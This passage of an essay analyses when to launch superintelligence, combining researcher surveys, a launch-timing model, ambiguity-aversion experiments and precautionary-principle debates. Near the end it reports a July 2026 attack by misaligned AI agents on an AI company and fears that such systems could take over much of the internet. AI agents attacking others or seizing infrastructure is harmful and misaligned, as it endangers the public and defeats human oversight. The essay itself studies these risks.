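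Many researchers also give some chance to the opposite of the outcome they expect. In their 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts found that 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

More AI researchers worry about harms that people would survive than about an AI takeover. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI could make false information easier to spread, about 70% said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main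 concern.

The most concrete forecasts are about politics. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that three or more would. Forecasters usually think of such changes as reversible, but V depends partly on whether AI could make them permanent, which the institute did not ask about.

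NDTV also reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimated a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Harm on that scale would be terrible but would barely change V, which covers the whole future.

A maxmin planner would never launch if the average, V, could be negative. The most useful figures on this come from the adversarial collaboration. The skeptical group put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Even if all of this 40% consisted of survivable misery after a successful launch, V would be negative only if the misery were at least 1.5 times as bad as the good futures are good. If the chance of misery were 10%,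 it would have to be nine times as bad. The forecasts don't measure how bad a miserable future would be, so someone who thinks lasting tyranny is far worse than extinction can keep a negative V in her range whatever the surveys find.

The evidence on δ also affects how much V matters. At the illustrative hazard of 0.2%, a planner who counts the present should never launch if V is below 500 years. At the forecasters' 0.07%, that threshold rises to about 1,430 years.

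### Putting the ranges together

When only the long run counts, a planner should wait if r·p0/(1 − p0) is greater than δ, with each quantity at its worst value. The table combines the defensible upper limits for the transition risk and the background hazard with two lower limits for safety progress, McAleese's guess of 2% a year and a tenth of that. The "break-even" column gives the slowest progress at which waiting still makes sense. The dates are calculations from the model, which assumes a constant hazard.

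| Highest δ and its source | Highest p0 | Break-even r | Date if r is at least 2% | Date if r is at least 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07%, forecasts | 25% | 0.21% | 100 years | now |
| 0.07%, forecasts | 75% | 0.02% | 155 years | 531 years |
| 2.5%, ordinary deaths | 25% | 7.5% | now | now |
| 2.5%, ordinary deaths | 75% | 0.83% | 15 years | now |
| 3.7%, nuclear record | 25% | 11% | now | now |
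| 3.7%, nuclear record | 75% | 1.2% | 7 years | now |

The rows with ordinary deaths leave out the value of the years before the launch. Including that value as Bostrom does, with V at 1,400 years, moves the 15-year date to between 16 and 17 years.

With the forecasters' hazard, pessimism favors delay in three cases out of four. The waits should be read as "much later," since no institution can keep a technology on hold for a century and the hazard would not stay the same for that long. With the higher hazards, pessimism favors speed unless the planner also takes a risk of 75% seriously and is confident that safety research makes at least moderate progress. At the AI Futures Project's rate of progress, 63% a year, every row would favor some delay, but a maxmin planner may use that rate only if she can rule out much slower progress.

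The top row has the most delicate result. The planner waits a century if r is at least 2% and launches at once if it might be as low as 0.2%, which is just under the break-even rate. But waiting by mistake does much less harm than launching by mistake. If she waits 100 years and progress turns out to be 0.2%, the chance of a good future is 74%, compared with 75% if she had launched at once. If she launches now and progress would have been 2%, the chance is 75%, compared with 90% if she had waited. A planner who minimizes regret over these two possibilities would wait, while a maxmin planner would launch at once to gain less than one percentage point in the worst case.

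That comparison depends on the forecasters being right about the background hazard. If δ is 0.22% a year, the rate implied by the experts' 15% for all causes including AI, waiting a century with slow safety progress lowers the chance of a good future from 75% to 64%. If δ were 3.7% a year, civilization would almost certainly not last the century, and even fast progress could not make up for that.

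## Experiments on unknown odds, and whether the attitude should guide policy

The evidence leaves a wide range for every quantity in the launch model. How much weight the bad end of each range should get depends on the planner's attitude to ambiguity. Most people avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn experiment, but later experiments show that this aversion is weaker and more changeable than his result suggests. Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether a planner should be averse to ambiguity.

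### How people bet when they do not know the odds

Hundreds of experiments have repeated Ellsberg's bets, usually with a moderate chance of winning money, and most find ambiguity aversion. Fewer have tested unlikely events or losses. The experiments that Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen review in *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015) suggest a fourfold pattern. People tend to avoid unknown odds for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and to prefer them for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. For example, someone with a known 10% chance of a prize may hope that unknown odds are better. Ellsberg suggested in 2011 that researchers had concentrated on the one setting where fear of bad odds is strongest.

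Earlier studies of the four settings used different designs, and those differences could have produced the pattern. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested all four with a single design. They recruited 501 people, with an average age of 24.5, and gave each person €20 and one type of bet. Two bags each held 100 colored chips, one in known proportions and the other in proportions that neither the participants nor the experimenters knew. Each participant picked the color that would count for them before hearing anything about the bets, so nobody could rig the unknown bag against them.

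Participants first chose between the two bags. They then made nine more choices with varying known odds, which showed what known chance they considered as good as the unknown one. Participants whose switching point fitted exact indifference counted as neutral, although some of them could have had a mild preference.

| Bet | Chose unknown odds, all participants | Chose unknown odds, non-neutral only | Share counted as neutral |
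|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% | 63% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% | 78% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% | 70% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% | 67% |
| 50% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 34% | 38% | 82% |
| 10% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 58% | 57% | 67% |
| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67% | 85% | 81% |

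About 70 people faced each bet. In Ellsberg's setting (the top row), 61% preferred the known odds, but the preference was weak. The median participant treated the unknown bag as equal to a known 48% chance of winning, just under even odds, whereas some earlier studies had found around 30%.

The non-neutral participants show the fourfold pattern clearly in the first four rows, but each row has only 17 to 26 of them. The neutral group also does not look fully neutral. For the 10% chance of losing €20, roughly four in five of its members chose the unknown bag, which is hard to explain if they were indifferent.

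The published version of the paper, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), has a milder title than the draft but reports the same result. People were mostly neutral or preferred the unknown odds, except when gains were moderately likely.

Ambiguity aversion seems to be widespread in Ellsberg's own setting. In *Off the charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much weaker aversion for losses. Their subtitle refers to "massive unexplained heterogeneity," so a planner who wanted to adopt the typical attitude would have trouble identifying it.

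### From €20 to a launch

The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose a planner thinks the transition risk today is between 0% and 40%, and values each launch date by a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The laboratory results suggest what the weights might be. If the median participant thought the unknown bag could hold any number of winning chips, treating it as a 48% chance of winning means putting 52% of the weight on the worst case. The table applies such weights to the earlier example, in which a neutral planner waits 33 years.

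| Attitude | Weight on the worst case | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| Median participant in Kocher and colleagues' experiment | 52% | 9 months |
| Median non-neutral participant | 57% | 2.6 years |
| Some earlier experiments | 70% | 6.7 years |
| Maxmin rule | 100% | 13.9 years |

These are original calculations. The weights would be higher if participants assumed a narrower range. If they thought the bag held between 40 and 60 winning chips, the median participant's weight would be 60% and the extra wait would be 3.6 years. Even then, the typical participant would be far less cautious than someone who follows the maxmin rule.

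The direction of the attitude also depends on how someone describes the launch. A launch that might equally succeed or fail can be described as a moderately likely gain (a 50% chance of a good future) or a moderately likely loss (a 50% chance of catastrophe). The non-neutral participants treated an unknown chance of either winning or losing as a known 43%. If the transition risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, it therefore counts as 57% under the gain description and 43% under the loss description. The best launch date is then 54 years away under the gain description and 48 years away under the loss description.

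The laboratory bet with a 10% chance of losing €10 and a 90% chance of winning €10 is the most like a launch, since many researchers put the transition risk near 10%. The two methods gave conflicting results for this bet. In the direct choice, 58% took the unknown odds, but in the list of nine choices, the median participant preferred a known 12% chance of loss to the unknown one.

There are stronger reasons not to apply these results to extinction. The participants could lose at most the €20 they had just received, and they could inspect the bag afterwards. Because they could pick any color, even odds were a natural best estimate for the unknown bag, but no similar symmetry gives a natural estimate of the transition risk. When Ellsberg's bet came up again in the list, 27% of participants changed their answer. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey found mixed results on whether laboratory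 attitudes predict behavior elsewhere.

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers rather than students, at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. They found that the policymakers were generally ambiguity averse and argued that this was not necessarily an irrational response to uncertainty. The result helps to predict how governments might react to a technology with unknown odds. But the participants were choosing between gambles, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strongly they would react to a danger to everyone, and it cannot show that the reaction would be right.

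### The objection that ambiguity aversion is incoherent

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that ambiguity aversion is not rational. If we accept Ellsberg's choices as rational, they say, we must also accept behavior that most economists consider absurd, such as turning down free information.

In the urn, for example, a maxmin player holds the bet on "black or yellow," which has a known two-in-three chance of winning. A referee draws the ball and announces whether it is yellow before she has to commit. If it is yellow, she wins with either "black or yellow" or "red or yellow." If it is not, the ball is red or black, and she updates the odds for each possible mixture of balls. The chance that the ball is red is now at least one in three, while the chance that it is black could be zero, so she switches to "red or yellow."

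She knows before the draw that she will switch, so listening to the referee amounts to holding "red or yellow" from the start, which guarantees only a one-in-three chance of winning. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she would pay up to $33 of the $100 prize to keep the referee quiet. An ambiguity-neutral player who thinks every color equally likely would pay nothing.

The maxmin planner who meant to launch after 13.5 years but kept postponing had the same problem. Her plan protected her against both rival accounts of the danger, but she abandoned it simply on learning that no catastrophe had happened. By the standards of that plan, she would do better if her successors could not respond to that news.

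Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation for ambiguity aversion. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more about it or can influence the odds, so suspicion of unknown odds is a useful habit. People apply the habit to urns, where it does not belong. Kocher and colleagues' design removes most grounds for suspicion, and they found much less aversion than some earlier studies did, which fits this explanation, although some aversion remained.

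A launch may be one case where the habit is useful, because the company knows more about its system than the public does and has commercial reasons to present it as safe. But a planner can distrust the company's risk estimate for this reason without being ambiguity averse. An ambiguity-neutral planner would also treat the estimate as biased and raise her own.

### The defense

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that coherence matters to rationality, but that a belief also needs a justification. Someone with no relevant information can pick a precise probability and act on it consistently, but the number is arbitrary. They consider it more rational to admit that the information is missing than to pretend otherwise.

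This argument is stronger for a launch than for the urn, where symmetry justifies equal odds. One planner could settle on a 20% transition risk and another on 5%, and both could apply their numbers consistently, so consistency gives neither a reason to prefer their own.

Marciano Siniscalchi answered the complaint about free information in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009). On his view, the player at the urn faces a trade-off between learning something and sticking to her plan. She does not dislike information as such, and would be happy to listen to the referee if she could bind herself to "black or yellow." The planner likewise needs a treaty or a law to hold her to year 13.5, and does not need to avoid information.

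That defense works for a planner who can bind her successors. Decisions about superintelligence would span several governments, and few commitments of that kind last for 13 years. A planner without such a commitment can still be ambiguity averse if she adopts the larger, time-consistent set of beliefs described earlier, but this lowers her guarantee by about three percentage points.

Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Schmeidler separated two standards of rationality in a 2010 paper. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Everyone can agree that launching after year 51 is a mistake, because later dates are worse under both rival accounts. Between today and year 51, waiting longer improves the outlook under one account and worsens it under the other.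 No argument can settle the date for people who consider both accounts possible, so the planner needs a further rule. She can defend the maxmin rule, though she cannot prove that it is right.

An ambiguity-neutral planner is in a similar position, since others cannot show that her weights on the accounts are right either. But if an argument persuades her to change her weights a little, her date changes a little, while a maxmin planner ignores every argument about how likely an account is until she excludes it altogether. For a decision that depends on evidence arriving over decades, this insensitivity seems a more serious weakness than the trouble with the referee.

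### The difference one makes oneself

Even if the attitude is permissible, it is unclear what it should apply to. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on decisions under risk, has examined this question for charitable giving. A donor might have to choose between a health program that is certain to add one unit of good and a program that cuts one percentage point from the chance of a disaster 100 units worse than normal life. The two programs have the same expected value.

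Nobody knows how much such a program achieves, though. If the reduction could be anything from zero to two percentage points, a donor who puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case values the program at half a unit and chooses the health program instead. Aversion to *risk* has the opposite effect. A donor who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes prefers the program that makes the disaster less likely, because its benefit falls in those outcomes. Someone with both attitudes could favor either program.

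Buchak also shows when an ambiguity-averse donor should split her money between two charities. If one charity's chance of success is 25% whenever the other's is 75%, and the reverse, splitting the money hedges against the unknown odds. Splitting does not help if both chances can be low at once. The maxmin planner likewise chose a compromise date between the two rival accounts because one danger was high when the other was low.

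These results assume that the world's other prospects are fixed. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) points out that donors who avoid ambiguous programs are usually averse to ambiguity about the difference they make. Donors averse to ambiguity about how well the world goes might choose differently. Humanity's chance of survival is already highly ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that efforts to prevent extinction make it more so.

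They illustrate the problem with two donors and two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture. Each donor picks an urn to bet on. One donor wins if the ball drawn from her urn is black, the other if it is red. A win at the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win at the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5 lives.

If each donor thinks her chance at the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, she prefers the known urn once she puts more than 62% of the weight on the worst case. When both choose the known urn, exactly one wins and 10 lives are saved. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would also have won, but the result would have been equivalent to saving 10.5 lives. The outcome is certainly worse because each donor avoids ambiguity in her own contribution, even though the ambiguity would have cancelled out between them. Greaves and colleagues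 conclude that such preferences do not express pure benevolence. They suspect that the preferences come from a desire for a meaningful life, which they allow may have some moral weight.

Applied to the launch date, this kind of aversion favors whatever plan already exists. Up to year 51, waiting helps if the first of the two rival accounts is true and hurts if the second is. An official who inherits a plan to launch today leaves it alone because in the worst case, where the second account is true, any delay would do harm. An official who inherits a plan to launch in year 51 also leaves it alone, because any earlier date would do harm if the first account is true. A maxmin planner concerned with how the world goes would choose year 13.5 in both cases.

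Officials may well reason this way, since people tend to blame them more for harm they cause than for harm they allow. This reasoning would make ambiguity aversion look like a reason for delay where the default is to wait, and a reason for speed where companies are already racing. Greaves and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, but it may not for a government facing several AI developers.

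### Risk avoidance and humanity's future

Philosophers have taken a separate debate, about risk rather than ambiguity, much further. It begins with Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*, which starts from the worst outcome an option could bring and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected value uses the chance itself as the weight. A risk-avoidant person might raise the chance to the power of 1.5, so that a 50% chance counts as 35%. She would then accept about 35 units for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing.

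In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the theory to the view that protecting the long-run future is the most urgent priority. In his model, humanity has four possible futures. The values below are in years of extremely happy human life, and the weights come from his formula with a power of 1.5.

| Future | Value | Chance | Risk-avoidant weight |
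|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinct within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Under ordinary expected value, a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 is therefore worth about a billion years of happy life, while saving 100 young children is worth about 7,000 years of ordinary life. Under the risk-avoidant weights, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so a moderately risk-avoidant donor should instead prefer a charity that works toward a painless end to humanity.

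Pettigrew presents the result as a problem for people who combine this view of value with concern for the long run, not as a reason to hasten extinction. He stays neutral on which of their assumptions they should give up. Extinction counts as a mild outcome in his argument because a worse one is possible. In Buchak's comparison of charities, the disaster was the worst possibility, so risk avoidance favored preventing it.

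The result also depends on how unlikely the happy future is. The power of 1.5 shrinks small chances of good outcomes drastically but large ones only a little. If the happy future were more likely than one in 10,000, and the miserable one were still 100 times less likely, the same donor would support preventing extinction. A successful transition is not a remote possibility in the launch model, so moderate risk avoidance alone would not make never launching the better choice.

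Ambiguity aversion can lead to the same conclusion without any risk avoidance. In Pettigrew's model, a maxmin donor would favor an early end if she could not rule out that the miserable future is even slightly more likely than the happy one. This donor resembles the planner who never launches because she cannot rule out a negative post-transition value.

Pettigrew also argues that the advice might apply even to people who do not mind risk. He imagines a climber who is roped to seven others she is leading and must choose between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent. Five of the eight would accept the danger and three would not. He thinks she should lead them down, because a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the risk-averse among them. Buchak holds a stronger principle, that when we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the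 most risk-avoidant one within reason. Pettigrew thinks this ignores too much evidence. He points out that governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for other people's attitudes cannot support this conclusion. In his example, two people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or they can flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both square the probability of the better outcome, so each values the coin flip at 2.75. If we add up the value each person places on the options, the safe option wins by 10 to 5.5. If we add up their welfare first, the coin flip wins, because the total is certain to be 11 instead of 10.

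Evaluating the options person by person respects each person's attitude, but it rules out an option whose total welfare is higher however the coin falls, so a planner who cares only about outcomes cannot use it. It may also break down when the choice affects who will exist, as any choice about extinction does. Adding up welfare first avoids both problems, but it no longer respects each person's attitude, which was the reason for the argument. Mogensen concludes that no known method both respects those attitudes and avoids these problems.

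Snowden (2019) argues that people may be averse to risk in their own affairs but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. If that is right, Bostrom's risk-averse planner is easier to defend than Pettigrew's donor, whose caution comes from a dislike of gambling. The planner delays the launch because an extra year of life is worth less to someone who already expects many.

A planner who wanted to adopt future people's attitudes to *ambiguity* would also face Mogensen's difficulty. Most of the people affected by a launch in 33 years have not been born, and the launch date affects who will be. She cannot ask them how they feel about unknown odds, and the experiments do not show a single attitude that she could assume on their behalf.

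## Precautionary arguments for delay and for speed

When governments and campaigners disagree about how fast to build AI, they usually appeal to precaution rather than to decision rules. Precaution is the idea that people who face a possible catastrophe should act before they have proof. It can support an early launch as well as a delay, because a catastrophe could also happen while people wait, though most people assume it favors delay.

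### A weak form and a strong form

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote two influential wordings of it. Under the weaker one, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under the stronger one, from the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, "the activities should not proceed" where people do not fully understand the possible harm. The stronger wording requires anyone who wants to do something new to show first that it is safe.

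The weak form of the precautionary principle only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. A government cannot refuse to restrict a launch merely because scientists disagree about the transition risk, and it cannot ignore pandemics merely because nobody knows their odds. Someone who sees superintelligence as the best defense against pandemics could therefore call an early launch a cost-effective measure. To decide whether it is one, planners need the same estimates as in the launch model.

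The strong form of the precautionary principle favors delay because it applies to acting, not to refraining, and nobody fully understands the effects of a launch. That distinction is hard to maintain for a long pause. To stop every country from building superintelligence for decades, governments would need inspections and enforcement on a scale nobody has tried, and nobody fully understands the effects of those either.

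The strong form can also require a very long wait. Suppose regulators allow a launch only when the transition risk reaches 1%. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 5% of its current level each year, they wait about 60 years. If other hazards have a 0.2% chance of destroying civilization each year, there is an 11% chance that this happens during the wait. At 1% a year, the chance is 45%.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

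The best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it is paralyzing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between," because every option carries some risk. In his view, people think the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar argument in 2002. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a ban, then a climate treaty must be banned too, because it could conceivably cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. Manson compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The usual reply to Pascal is that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers.

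Choosing a launch date raises the same problem, even without far-fetched scenarios. In the standard example, with a 20% transition risk, 5% yearly safety progress and a 0.2% background hazard, the best date is 33 years away. Waiting until then carries a 6% chance of a background catastrophe, and the launch itself carries a risk of almost 4%. Every other date also carries some risk, as does never launching, so a planner who asks only whether a catastrophe is possible cannot choose between them. The maxmin planner can choose because she compares how likely catastrophe is in the worst case, but she loses this ability if she refuses to rule anything out.

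### Counting only credible threats

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that people should be guided by the worst case only under certain conditions. He took three of them from John Rawls: the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have results they cannot accept. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, which rules out Manson's imagined chain of events.

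The realism test favors neither delaying nor accelerating superintelligence, because the surveys of AI researchers and Ord's estimates show that informed people take both a failed launch and an engineered pandemic seriously. The test still helps a maxmin planner, who can drop possibilities whose only support is that nobody has disproved them.

Rawls's conditions fit some people better than others. Someone who is content with the present world and expects it to last is guaranteed a lot by waiting, so Gardiner's principle favors delay for them, perhaps forever. Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a 1,000-year life, which suggests that many people feel this way. A seriously ill person has no such guarantee, and neither does a planner who cares only about the long run, since humanity eventually dies out if it never launches advanced AI. The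 principle gives them no reason to wait.

Another way to break the tie is to compare the size of the dangers. Forecasters' estimates imply a background hazard of 0.07% a year, so humanity would have to wait 150 years to face as much danger as in a single launch with a 10% risk. The wait would be about four years at the rate of ordinary deaths in Bostrom's model, 2.5% a year. If ordinary deaths do not count, a ten-year delay looks much safer than such a launch.

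But a planner who delays still has to launch later, so delay removes only the risk that safety work eliminates in the meantime. If the launch risk falls by 2% a year, waiting ten years lowers it from 10% to 8.2% and adds about 0.7 points of background danger. If it falls by 0.5% a year, waiting removes only half a point, which is less than it adds. At this level of background danger, delay reduces total risk only if safety work lowers the launch risk by more than about 0.6% a year.

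### Precautions that do not create an equal danger

In a 2015 book on the precautionary principle, Daniel Steel required precautions to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. Among consistent precautions, he argued, people should choose the less costly.

An indefinite ban on superintelligence fails this test if the principle covers every plausible route to extinction, because a pandemic or war could cause extinction during the ban. To get an answer, planners have to set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. The table applies the same limit to waiting and to launching. It shows the longest acceptable wait and how fast safety work must lower a 20% transition risk during that time for the launch to meet the limit. These are original calculations.

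| Highest chance of catastrophe allowed | Longest wait, hazard 0.07% | Safety progress needed | Longest wait, hazard 0.2% | Safety progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 years | 21% a year | 5 years | 60% a year |
| 2% | 29 years | 8% a year | 10 years | 23% a year |
| 5% | 73 years | 1.9% a year | 26 years | 5.4% a year |

Launching today exceeds every risk limit in the table, so only a later date could meet one. Steel's requirement therefore favors delay, but only for a limited time. If safety work is slower than the table requires, no date meets the limit and the requirement again rules out every option. Gan's regulator, who promised both a ceiling on danger and a deadline, was in much the same position. The limit is also arbitrary, and a planner who allows a 5% risk from waiting and a 5% risk from launching accepts a total risk of almost 10%.

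Steel's preference for less burdensome precautions gives a further reason to delay. Governments can reduce the background hazard with disease surveillance, vaccines and arms control, without launching AI. If they halved it from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, the best chance of a good future in the standard example would rise from 90% to 94%. Anyone who argues for an early launch as a precaution against pandemics or war has to show that measures like these would not be enough.

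### Whether states have a legal duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether this threat exists at all, whereas for some other technologies they agree that a risk exists but not on how likely the harm is. Druzin and colleagues think precaution covers AI too.

Druzin and colleagues also apply the precautionary principle beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a trade agreement on food safety, and European Union court rulings on public health. They argue that precaution can be a duty as well as a permission. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of a state's general duty of diligence, which applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks." Druzin and colleagues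 connect this to the right to life because human rights courts can hear complaints that few other international courts could.

Druzin and colleagues also think AI developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, since developers have most of the information. This strong form of the precautionary principle has much less legal support. They cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was a general principle of international law. Even if the principle only permits precautionary measures, it could help states defend restrictions on AI in trade disputes.

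Opponents of such regulation often cite Sunstein. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, argues that AI's benefits are certain while the danger of extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown. For these he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle," which calls for a large margin of safety and the cheapest effective means of achieving it.

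In their legal argument, Druzin and colleagues are pessimistic about the transition risk but leave out the background hazard. They compare AI with nuclear war to show how serious the threat is, but they do not count nuclear war as a danger of waiting. The same duty of diligence would seem to cover nuclear war and pandemics. A state could meet all these duties at once by regulating AI and improving its other defenses, so the law, on their reading, supports delay more than speed, though it does not set how long a delay should last.

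### The worst cases invoked for delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic view of launching superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Bostrom, they consider doom almost certain and want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty with no end date. Yet they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help guide the transition.

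They are pessimistic about the transition risk today and about how much ordinary safety research might lower it. They are hopeful that enhanced researchers would do better, that the treaty would hold, and that civilization would survive the wait. To see how much these hopes matter, suppose the transition risk is 99%, stays there for 40 years, and then falls by 10% a year. If the background hazard is 0.2% a year, the best launch date is 79 years away and gives an 84% chance of a good future, compared with 1% for launching today. If the hazard is 1% a year, the best date gives a 48% chance, which is still far better than launching today.

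So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds even if the background hazard is not low, as long as they are right about the risk of launching today. If that risk is 20% instead of 99%, waiting through the same 40 years without progress raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 86% at a background hazard of 0.2%, but lowers it to 56% at a hazard of 1%. People who support a long ban but think the transition risk is moderate therefore also need to be confident that the background hazard is low.

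In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." More than 1,100 people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter came the week after OpenAI disclosed the July attack on another AI company, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

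In the signatories' worst case, the transition risk rises with time because AI improves faster than safety research. They are hopeful that governments would use the extra time well. But they asked only for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown yet, so their case depends less on any single estimate.

Suppose the transition risk today is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, that it falls by 5% a year, and that companies will launch in five years unless someone can stop them. Suppose also that by then everyone will know which figure is right. With a background hazard of 0.2%, the ability to wait raises the average chance of a good future from 84% to 93%. With a hazard of 1%, it raises the chance only from 80% to 83%. In the model, the ability to wait can never do harm, because a planner who has it can choose not to use it.

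Real governments might use them badly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the signatories' doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new institutions will not become excessive.

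Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls for slower improvement of AI models for two reasons. First, AI is now helping to build its successors, so progress has sped up sharply. Second, the agents that attacked another company in July showed what a group of misaligned systems might do, and Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. Haggstrom had criticized an earlier essay by Amodei for dismissing theoretical predictions of disaster without explaining why they would fail. In the September essay, Amodei bases his concern on a failure that has already happened.

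Amodei is pessimistic about what will happen without a slowdown and optimistic about how fast safety work can reduce the risk. He believes an extra year or two, spent well, could "greatly reduce" it. If that means halving the risk, safety work would have to lower it at a rate of 35% to 69% a year, whereas McAleese guessed about 2% in 2022. Amodei attributes the difference to earlier models being too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and calls current models a gold mine. This fits the burst of progress that Bostrom expects.

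Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the people who build and govern AI can change the odds of a bad outcome. He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small." He also calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project disagreed within a day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require international coordination. The project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible so that the US can negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, the project thinks the US should resume as slowly as it can without losing the race.

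Part of this disagreement is about the target level of risk, not the speed of safety research. The project earlier judged that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If every further year removed the same share of the remaining risk, the risk would be 21% after two years, which Amodei might call greatly reduced, and 1% after about seven. The project is more pessimistic than Amodei about the launch but more hopeful about negotiations with China.

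### The worst cases invoked for speed

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom writes that one could equally say if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies, since most people who have ever lived are already dead and the rest will die within decades.

The death rate is one of the best-known numbers in the debate, so this argument does not rest on pessimism about an unknown quantity. We don't know how much superintelligence would lower that rate. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is optimistic, so pessimism about the reduction favors waiting.

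His model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, based on an average of 40 remaining years of life. But the 170,000 deaths a day he cites are about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With a 50% transition risk and 2% yearly safety progress, launching now is best under his formula. At the actual death rate, waiting one year would lower the transition risk by about 1 point, and deaths during that year would offset only about 0.4 points of that gain, so the first year of waiting is worthwhile. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so this correction matters less for long delays.

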